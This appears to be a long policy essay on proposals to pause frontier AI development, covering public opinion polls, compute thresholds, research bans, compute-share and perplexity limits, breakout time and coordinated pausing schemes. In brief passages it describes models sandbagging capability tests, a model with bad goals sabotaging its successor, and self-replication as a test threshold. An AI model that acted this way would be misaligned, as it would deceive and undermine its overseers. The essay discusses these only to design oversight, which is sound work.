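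Asking people whether they would accept slower AI progress is a weak test of their commitment to a pause, because many want slower progress anyway. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A pause could also lower the value of shares, including those in people's pensions, and delay medical treatments that AI might help discover. Support might well be lower if a pollster named those losses.

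Concern about China has a clearer effect on support. By mid-2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, had asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits on AI development fell from 66% to 50%, but remained higher than support for developing it as fast as possible, which rose from 19% to 33%. Some of the change may have come from respondents hearing only one side's argument between the two questions.

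Newer polls differ on how people weigh this trade-off. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But a Politico poll in September found respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

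The wording may explain much of this. "Stricter rules" can mean testing a model before release, whereas slowing down is closer to a pause. All these questions are also premised on the United States acting while China carries on. Plan A and the MIRI draft agreement would bind both countries, so a person who rejects a one-sided slowdown could support either without contradiction.

However, that person would have to believe that China would comply. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. A treaty with inspections might reassure some of them, but others might dismiss any treaty with China as naive. None of these polls described inspections, chip registers or penalties, so there is the least evidence of public opinion on the part of the detailed plans that took the most work.

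A survey about weapons by CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, comes closer. It asked Americans to assess arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found each opposing argument convincing, including that enemies could gain the upper hand by using such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found each supporting argument convincing, and in the end 74% favoured working towards the treaty. So people can take the problem of rivals seriously and still want an agreement, at least about a weapon. General-purpose AI may be harder to give up, since many people use it every day.

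### Experiments that vary one term at a time

Comparing polls is a poor way to find out how one term of a proposal affects support, because two polls nearly always differ in several ways. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying the terms of the proposals people see. Almost no one seems to have run one on AI agreements. The closest study, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

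The proposals varied in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether the government or the companies themselves set the rules, and whether regulation was national or international. Respondents saw two of the eight possible proposals at a time and picked one.

If someone prefers a safety-focused international proposal to an innovation-focused national one, that choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. But because a computer assigns the terms at random, about half of the safety proposals are international and half national, and the same is true of the innovation proposals. Over thousands of choices, the other terms balance out. If people still pick the safety proposals more often, the reason must be the word "safety" and whatever they take it to imply.

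People chose one proposal from each pair, so the average proposal was chosen 50% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of 12 percentage points between the two aims, so people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The gaps for the other two terms were about a quarter as large, with people preferring government rules to company rules and international regulation to national.

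The last result is less encouraging for a US-China agreement than it looks. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. But people across the seven countries gave even the less popular options an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, so including a less popular option seems to lose a proposal some support without making it unpopular.

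Lundgren and Tallberg did not include a pause or vary duration, cost or enforcement. The best evidence on those terms is about climate change. In a conjoint experiment published in *PNAS* in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve varied the terms of a climate agreement and measured support for it in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was higher when the agreement cost less, shared the cost in a way people thought fair, covered more countries, and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets.

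If AI agreements work the same way, details that reveal costs would reduce support, while details that make others likely to do their part would increase it. A long treaty contains both kinds, so a campaigner could predict little about the public's reaction from its length alone. The comparison is imperfect because households would pay for climate policy through energy and fuel, whereas most people would never deal with chip inspections directly. Respondents in such an experiment also read a short list of terms without seeing months of advertising from companies that stand to lose money.

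### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry lost nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results show that voters will back a concrete limit on a powerful industry when they know what it applies to and where.

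Opponents of the data centres talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Most could have voted the same way about any large factory with the same effects, whatever they thought of superintelligence. Campaigners also have most reason to seek a vote where a project has already made people angry, so the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. A developer who loses in one town can try another, so blocking a data centre in one place may not reduce the total number of chips.

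National polls on data centres vary a lot with the question. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of 1,330 adults opposed new ones in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In an August Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed one in their community. In a June poll by Milltown, reported by Axios, 49% supported a moratorium on building new data centres and 16% opposed it, though only 34% opposed having one near their home.

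The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning a local data centre also depends on the alternative. When the only other choice was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. That fell to 38% when the other choice was a data centre whose AI had to meet rules on safety, security, transparency and job protection. Those rules wouldn't save water or lower electricity bills, so some opponents were probably worried about AI itself or about unaccountable companies. A ballot measure usually offers only yes or no, so legislators can't learn from the margin of victory how many of the winning voters would have settled for regulation.

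### From approval to adoption

People can approve of a policy without rewarding politicians who adopt it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. A senator who ignores a 68% majority may therefore lose few votes, while the companies on the other side care a great deal about AI. This could change, since 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

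Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely Democratic candidates for president avoiding the idea of a pause. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson called their avoidance "a big strategic error". Candidates in the 2026 midterm elections were quicker to endorse a halt to data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. President Trump continued to resist a slowdown, although 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

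Decision-makers' preferences may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Voters can sometimes bypass decision-makers with a local ballot measure, but they cannot ratify a treaty that way, and the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982 could only advise the federal government.

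An international pause would also depend on countries where there has been little polling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom but notes that data from most countries is sparse. In China, whose agreement matters most after that of the United States, Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulating AI but no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation.

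## What a pause would limit

A law or treaty pausing "advanced AI" needs a rule that a company can follow and an inspector can check, whereas a poll can leave the term undefined. Scher and colleagues would prefer a rule about what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Planners have therefore proposed limiting things that are easier to observe and usually go along with capability: the computation used in training, the research that improves training methods, or the pace at which companies improve their models. A newer idea is to choose how long a violator should need to build something dangerous, then work out which limits would ensure it takes that long.

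### Training compute

Under the MIRI draft agreement, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the facility. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The draft would set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, some of which already took more than 10^24 FLOP to make. A technical body could grant exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

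To apply these rules, an inspector has to estimate the size of a run before it happens. The usual formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training examples, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

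DeepSeek-R1 provides a check on the formula. DeepSeek made it from an earlier model, which uses 37 billion parameters to process each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is close to the estimate of 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use, and more than three times their threshold for a ban. The model has 671 billion parameters altogether, but only a fraction of them work on any one token, so an inspector who used the total would overestimate the run by a factor of 18. The formula also leaves out much of the work in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Inspectors would have to count that separately.

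Planners disagree about how much compute a training run should be allowed to use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a threshold. The level at which a run becomes illegal varies from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, both ban runs above 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25. So DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal to train under the MIRI draft, but its training run was too small to need a licence under either of these plans.

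Both plans also cap the hardware's processing speed. At Aguirre's maximum of 10^20 operations a second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 116 days. The maximum in *A Narrow Path* is a tenth of that, so the same run would take more than three years, and the speed limit would usually stop a company long before the FLOP limit did.

DeepSeek-R1 is below both of PauseAI's numerical limits, 10^25 FLOP and 10^12 parameters, although it outperforms the original GPT-4 on many reasoning tasks. Only PauseAI's remaining test would cover it. That test is whether the makers can expect a model to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, and a company could dispute what it had expected. PauseAI also proposes an agency that would approve new training runs, and it suggests a much lower threshold for requiring approval, such as a billion parameters, which is low enough to include models that a university might train.

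Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also expect methods to improve before any agreement comes into force. Arms control offers precedents for a limit below the current level. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is milder in that companies could keep running the models they already have.

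The limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities helps enforce the 10^24 FLOP threshold. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to complete a run that large, so nobody could train an illegal model on them in a reasonable time. But they would take only two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, so someone with a small, legal and unmonitored cluster could complete a run that requires the inspectors' approval without getting it.

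### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP less strict every year. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every *d* months. After *t* months, a threshold of C FLOP allows a capability that would have taken C × 2^(t/d) FLOP at the start. If *d* is 8, the multiplier after three years is 2^(36/8), or about 23.

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gives a range of about 5 to 14 months. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite comes from the same work and makes the multiplier 27.

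| Halving time | Basis | Multiplier after three years | What a 10^24 threshold would then allow, in FLOP at the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Slow end of the range | 6 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | Central estimate | 23 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 7.6 months | Threefold improvement a year | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | Fast end of the range | 147 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 4 months | Central estimate at double speed | 512 | 5 × 10^26 |

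Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, before AI did much of the research. The last row shows what would happen if algorithmic progress had since doubled in speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes that plausible, though METR measured overall improvement, not just improvement from algorithms.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic in assuming that researchers would keep improving their methods at the same rate under the agreement. With large training runs banned, they would find it harder to learn whether a method that works in a small model also works in a big one.

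Governments would have to lower the threshold to keep the permitted capability constant. At a threefold improvement a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and the limit on unmonitored H100s from 16 to less than one. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold fell, enforcement would first fail because of hidden facilities, since a small one looks like any other building.

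The politics also make the rule more likely to loosen over time. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it. The two countries would have to agree on lower thresholds repeatedly to keep the rule as strict as it was on the first day.

### Banning research or publishing it

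Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they want to ban research that advances general AI because a compute threshold alone would weaken as algorithms improve. If a ban halved the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would be less than 5 times as efficient after three years, instead of 23 times.

They worry even more about a sudden advance, since steady progress gives governments some warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly equal to two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs few chips, and limiting chips would then do little.

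Scher and colleagues broadly define the methods behind frontier models to include model design, data selection and generation, training algorithms, and ways of dividing a training run among many chips. For medium-sized runs, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research.

But the definition leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting (finding better instructions for an existing model), so companies could presumably keep getting more out of the models they have. The drafters estimated in 2025 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but AI systems now do some of this research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of the company's research that AI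 performs. If an existing model can do the work of a skilled researcher, anyone who can run it has some ability to break the ban.

A regulator would also have trouble deciding which research to forbid. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, discusses a similar problem with rules that reward safety research. It predicts that most projects will mix safety and capability work, and that companies will know far more about their projects than the regulator does. The MIRI ban would face the same difficulty. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and more useful.

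Plan A avoids the problem by having companies publish their research instead, which should weaken the incentive to work on capabilities. Suppose a company can spend $30 million to develop a method that would give it a $100 million advantage over its rivals. If it has to publish the method, its rivals get it too, and the company has spent $30 million without gaining an advantage.

This would not discourage everyone. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, though no rule required it, and companies around the world then used it. Scientists often publish for recognition, and governments pay for research that no company would. Under Plan A, such discoveries would continue and also reach anyone running a secret project, who could then do more with a few hidden chips. Under a ban, a secret project would mostly have to make its own discoveries, but regulators would know less about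 what was possible.

Whether to publish research therefore depends partly on how confident governments are that they have found all the chips. If they have, publication is fairly safe because everyone who can use a new method is under supervision. If many chips are missing, each published improvement makes the missing ones more dangerous. The AI Futures Project also thinks publishing everything makes less sense for a purely domestic US policy, under which it would require publication only of safety research.

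### Limiting the pace

The AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals in about a week and considers them less well developed than Plan A. They are for American companies, and most are meant to slow AI progress without stopping it.

The simplest proposal would pause training by requiring companies to use all of their working chips to run existing models for customers. Companies would still earn revenue. Their engineers could keep making the models cheaper to run, and they might also prepare large amounts of training data in advance.

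A looser version would reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, with the results published. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. AI Futures assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. The safety share would start at only about 5%, in case companies found ways to use it for capabilities, and would rise once the rules worked. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them use compute reserved for customers for research.

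Companies already track their compute by purpose, and Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation. The main weakness of limiting the share of compute used for research is that the amount can still grow as total compute grows. If a company that now uses 60% of its compute for research had to cut that to 5%, but its total compute doubled every year, it would be doing as much research as before in a little over three and a half years.

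AI Futures wants regulators to adjust the shares based on a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. This connects the rule to what models can do but gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. A model can do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and looking for signs that the company had trained it to underperform.

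An alternative is to let AI help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, for example, a company could use only models that it had finished by about the beginning of March. The rule becomes stricter when progress speeds up. If models improve by one point a month on some index, researchers have to use models nine points behind the newest, and if they improve by four points a month, the gap is 36 points. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research might therefore accept the rule, since it would slow research only slightly if they were right. The delay would also give the public time to use a model before it helped to build its successor, and would make it harder for a new model with bad goals to sabotage the next one.

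But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, because a programmer may use the same assistant to fix a payment page and to improve code that trains AI models. The rule also doesn't limit how many chips a company uses, so human researchers with older models could still make progress.

AI Futures thinks the best rule, if competent people ran it, would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster. A company could then earn permission to move faster by choosing a safer design or monitoring its models more closely. The group's example is a maximum of 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk after 17 months would be

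1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The group gives the same 40% as an example of the best the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It admits that the monthly limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

Nobody can measure such a risk the way an inspector can count chips, so the limit would depend on the assessors' opinions. Companies would pressure them to give low estimates, and a government could punish a company it disliked by encouraging high ones. A rule about compute shares is cruder but harder to abuse. Even a well-run rule might do harm if other countries did not join, since Gan found that some pacing rules can raise global risk.

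### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a proposal that introduced a different measure. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented that its "evolving limits" amounted to no limits. Whether he is right depends on who sets the thresholds and what they measure.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over a test set is the log-perplexity,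 and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict well, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

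The speed of recent progress affects how soon companies would reach any limit on this scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate but would take less than five months at the newer one. Companies that agreed on a limit of 0.70 might therefore reach it before they had agreed on the safeguards.

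A perplexity limit would close a large gap in compute thresholds. If a company discovers a method that gets the same predictions from a tenth of the computation, it could use that method to train a model that predicts better without crossing a FLOP threshold, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

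On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

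Models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists models' losses beside their scores on a capability index. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. A limit on loss can even ban the less capable of two models and allow the other. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149, so a rule against going below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

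Kaplan also objects that companies could change the number by adjusting how they set up the training or the test, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. A shared limit would need a shared test set, which someone would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

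*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's study of models that anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A perplexity limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and it would probably slow it by less, since companies would move staff and money to the methods it left open. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

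Pachocki proposed limits that combine loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's examples count more against using loss alone than against the whole idea. Kaplan also wants several measures, which according to oaoage would include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make it harder for a company to satisfy the rule while still making progress in ways the rule doesn't measure. But somebody would have to decide what happens when one measure passes its limit and the others don't.

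### Limiting how quickly someone could reach danger

Under any of these limits, a company or government might secretly build on the most capable legal model and reach a dangerous level before anyone could respond, even if that model is safe. A September 2026 proposal, written ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, addresses this by basing the limit on breakout time, the time a party that breaks a pause would need to reach a dangerous capability.

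The model for this is Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, to enrich it to no more than 3.67%, and to run about 5,000 centrifuges of an old type at its main enrichment plant. The negotiators chose these limits together so that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. None of the limits marks a point at which uranium becomes dangerous, and the negotiators could have reached the same result by allowing more centrifuges and less uranium.

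The proposal applies the same method to AI. It counts AI as dangerous if the AI can improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. A pause would permit only models and chips that leave a skilled, well-funded team at least two or three years from building such AI. The better the permitted models, the fewer chips a pause could allow.

The starting model matters so much because AI helps to build its successors. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 1, and the speed of progress is proportional to the capability already reached. The time from a level *x* to danger is then proportional to ln(1/*x*). If a team starting at 0.6 needs two years to reach danger, a team starting at 0.8 needs ten and a half months. If progress were steady, the second team would need a year.

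Limiting chips would lengthen the breakout time, but perhaps not by much. Kokotajlo guessed that a hundred times as much compute makes AI research about ten times faster, so speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. If so, governments would have to take away about three quarters of the chips to double the breakout time.

The author thinks that AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without help, which is less than the breakout time the proposal asks for. The author therefore accepts that a pause may require deleting some existing models, and suggests at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If a more efficient method leaked during the pause, the authorities could delete further models or reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

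However, nobody can delete a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The author estimates that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading ones. If they are also six to eight months further from danger, deleting every better model would raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. So deletion alone might not raise it to two years, and is unlikely to raise it to three. Limits on chips and research would have to provide the rest. Customers would also lose models they use every day, and inspectors would struggle to prove that a company had not kept a copy.

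The comparison with Iran is also weaker than it seems, because uranium gets easier to enrich as the process goes on. By the time it reaches 20%, a country has done about nine tenths of the work of getting it to weapons grade. The proposal contrasts AI with uranium on the grounds that having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up making the rest, but that is true only of the quantity. Physicists can calculate the work of enrichment precisely, while nobody has a reliable formula for how quickly a team could turn a given model and number of chips into something dangerous. The author knows this and asks for two or three years partly in the hope that the real figure will be at least one.

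Scher and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their draft. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips, so a country that left the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them because people would lose the AI they already use. Their draft relies instead on inspections and the threat of enforcement.

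Breakout time is therefore more a way of choosing the other limits than a limit itself. A government would still have to announce how many chips a company may have, which models it may keep and what research it may do. But breakout time gives negotiators a reason to choose one number over another, which the round figures in the other plans mostly lack. Negotiators could also use it to decide when to change the number.

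### The limits compared

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10^24 to 10^27 FLOP) | Large training runs, before they start | Better algorithms; small runs; better use of existing models | New large models, including harmless ones; supervision of medium-sized runs |
| Ban on capability research | Steady algorithmic progress and some sudden advances | Secret work; better prompting; research by AI systems | Scientific freedom; some safety research |
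| Publication of all research | Secret advantages, and some of the incentive to seek them | Discoveries by people who would publish anyway | Trade secrets; gives new methods to anyone with hidden chips |
| Compute shares (70% customers, 25% safety) | Heavy spending on capability research | Growth in total compute; useful findings from safety research | Slower progress; auditors inside companies |
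| Nine-month-old models for AI research | Rapid self-acceleration | Progress by people using older models | Slower research; disputes over what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit (for example, 1% a month) | Dangerous practices at any level of compute | Risks that the assessors underestimate | A large expert staff; room for political abuse |
| Perplexity | Better pretraining, whether from chips, data or algorithms | Gains from reinforcement learning | May push companies towards more dangerous methods |
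| Breakout time (two to three years) | Permitted models and chips that leave too little time to respond | Errors in the estimate; models that people have already downloaded | Deletion of some existing models; fewer chips |

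## When a pause would start

Planners differ on when a pause should start. Some want it to start right away, some would wait until a test or an event shows that AI has become too dangerous, and others would begin with preparations and work up to a full halt. The choice also affects who is in charge, because a company can stop its own training immediately, but only governments can make its rivals stop.

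### Stopping now or saving the pause for later

Many people who favour an eventual pause think it is too early for one. They expect safety researchers to learn most from the most advanced models, and they worry that the world will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, so an early pause might prevent a later one. The public might also turn against AI safety if the early pause seemed pointless. Some also think today's models are not dangerous.

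Those who want to stop as soon as possible reply that nobody can halt AI at a chosen moment, since a pause takes time to arrange and AI keeps improving in the meantime. They also think a first pause would make a second one easier, because the institutions would exist and people would have seen that it can be done. Finally, they argue that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so anyone who waits to be sure will start too late.

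The best-known plan for waiting is what Astral Codex Ten calls the "surgical pause". The leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous and wait for almost as long as their lead over less careful rivals. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the Western companies would pause for slightly less than two years. In theory a single company with a big enough lead could do this alone. But perhaps nobody will know how close the danger is or how long the lead is, so supporters of the plan suggest being very conservative about both.

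Being conservative can mean starting early. Suppose the best guess is that AI will become dangerous in 18 months, and the error in that guess follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months. To have a 95% chance of stopping in time, developers must stop about 8 months from now, 10 months before the expected date. If governments need 6 months to put a pause into force, they have 2 months left to decide. If the standard deviation were 8 months, they would have needed to decide a month ago.

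The case for saving a pause for later depends on who is pausing. A company acting alone has a fixed lead, and each month of pausing uses up a month of it. If a pause binds every major developer, none of them loses its lead, and the pause's length depends mostly on political support, which might or might not grow with practice. Covid is a discouraging precedent, since opponents of lockdowns have had years to organise and a government might find new ones harder to impose. But the American vaccine programme left behind methods that would help in the next pandemic, and a halt to AI training would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown. One person who wanted work on a pause to begin quickly still thought an early pause was about as likely to hurt the chances of a later one as to help them. There is too little evidence to be more confident than that.

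The argument from preparation time is stronger. An international pause needs public support, a technical design and negotiations that will probably fail the first time, and the final agreement might take effect two years after the signing. If AI progresses at twice its earlier speed, as METR estimates it does at Anthropic, those two years would bring four years of progress at the old rate. A purely American stop could be much faster. The US government's controls on Anthropic's Fable model in mid-2026 restricted who could use the model, not what the company could develop. Under such controls, a company can keep training while outsiders lose the chance to study the model. The controls therefore don't show that officials could order the big companies to stop and work out the details later, although some people took them as evidence of this.

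### Pausing when a model fails a test

An anonymous researcher at a leading AI company argued for a conditional pause in the 2023 debate. Regulators would make a company stop improving its models once one reached a set score on standard tests. The company could continue only after showing that the feared harm would not follow. For example, a company might have to stop when its model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running.

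The researcher expected this to win more support than an immediate pause, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and companies would not at first have to give up anything they are already doing. The drawbacks are that the rule is harder to explain, has more parts that a company could manipulate, and might start the pause too late. To address the last problem, the researcher proposed setting the bar low enough that models reach it early, but this gives up some of the advantage of waiting. Testers can also only examine a model that already exists. If a model could do serious harm during training, a limit on compute would be safer, because it applies before training begins.

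A company that pauses alone may only hand its lead to someone else. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in 2023 that would stop the other developers as well. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
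3. The other developers learn of the result, from the company itself, from a public announcement or from a third party. They then stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from thieves, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the model meets certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as failing, and they call this one of the most difficult parts of the scheme. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. These aims conflict more when one failure stops everyone. Suppose four companies each test five models a year, and the tests wrongly fail a safe model 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

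1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A stricter definition of failure would reduce the false alarms but increase the number of dangerous models that pass. Regulators could instead repeat a failed test before telling other companies to stop, though this would cause some delay.

The scheme also leaves open which models are "similar". If the definition is narrow, a rival whose model has a different design can carry on and overtake the company that reported the problem. The second and fourth steps are also in some tension. The second stops fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works, while the fourth suggests fine-tuning to make the model safer. An inspector would have to decide whether a company was fine-tuning for safety or for another purpose.

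Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure makes a company do it. In the second, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor, who tests all their models and, when one fails, tells the other developers. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

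In the first two versions, a company can avoid a pause by not testing very hard or by keeping quiet about the result. The auditor in the third version solves this problem. It may also reduce the legal risk, because the companies communicate through a third party. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, and Alaga and Schuett see this as a major obstacle. Only the fourth version applies to a company that refuses to take part, and only in countries that pass the law.

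Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Much of this agreement is probably due to the word "sufficiently", which leaves the threshold undefined.

### What has become of company promises to stop

Anthropic's first safety policies came close to the voluntary version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policies defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place in time. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

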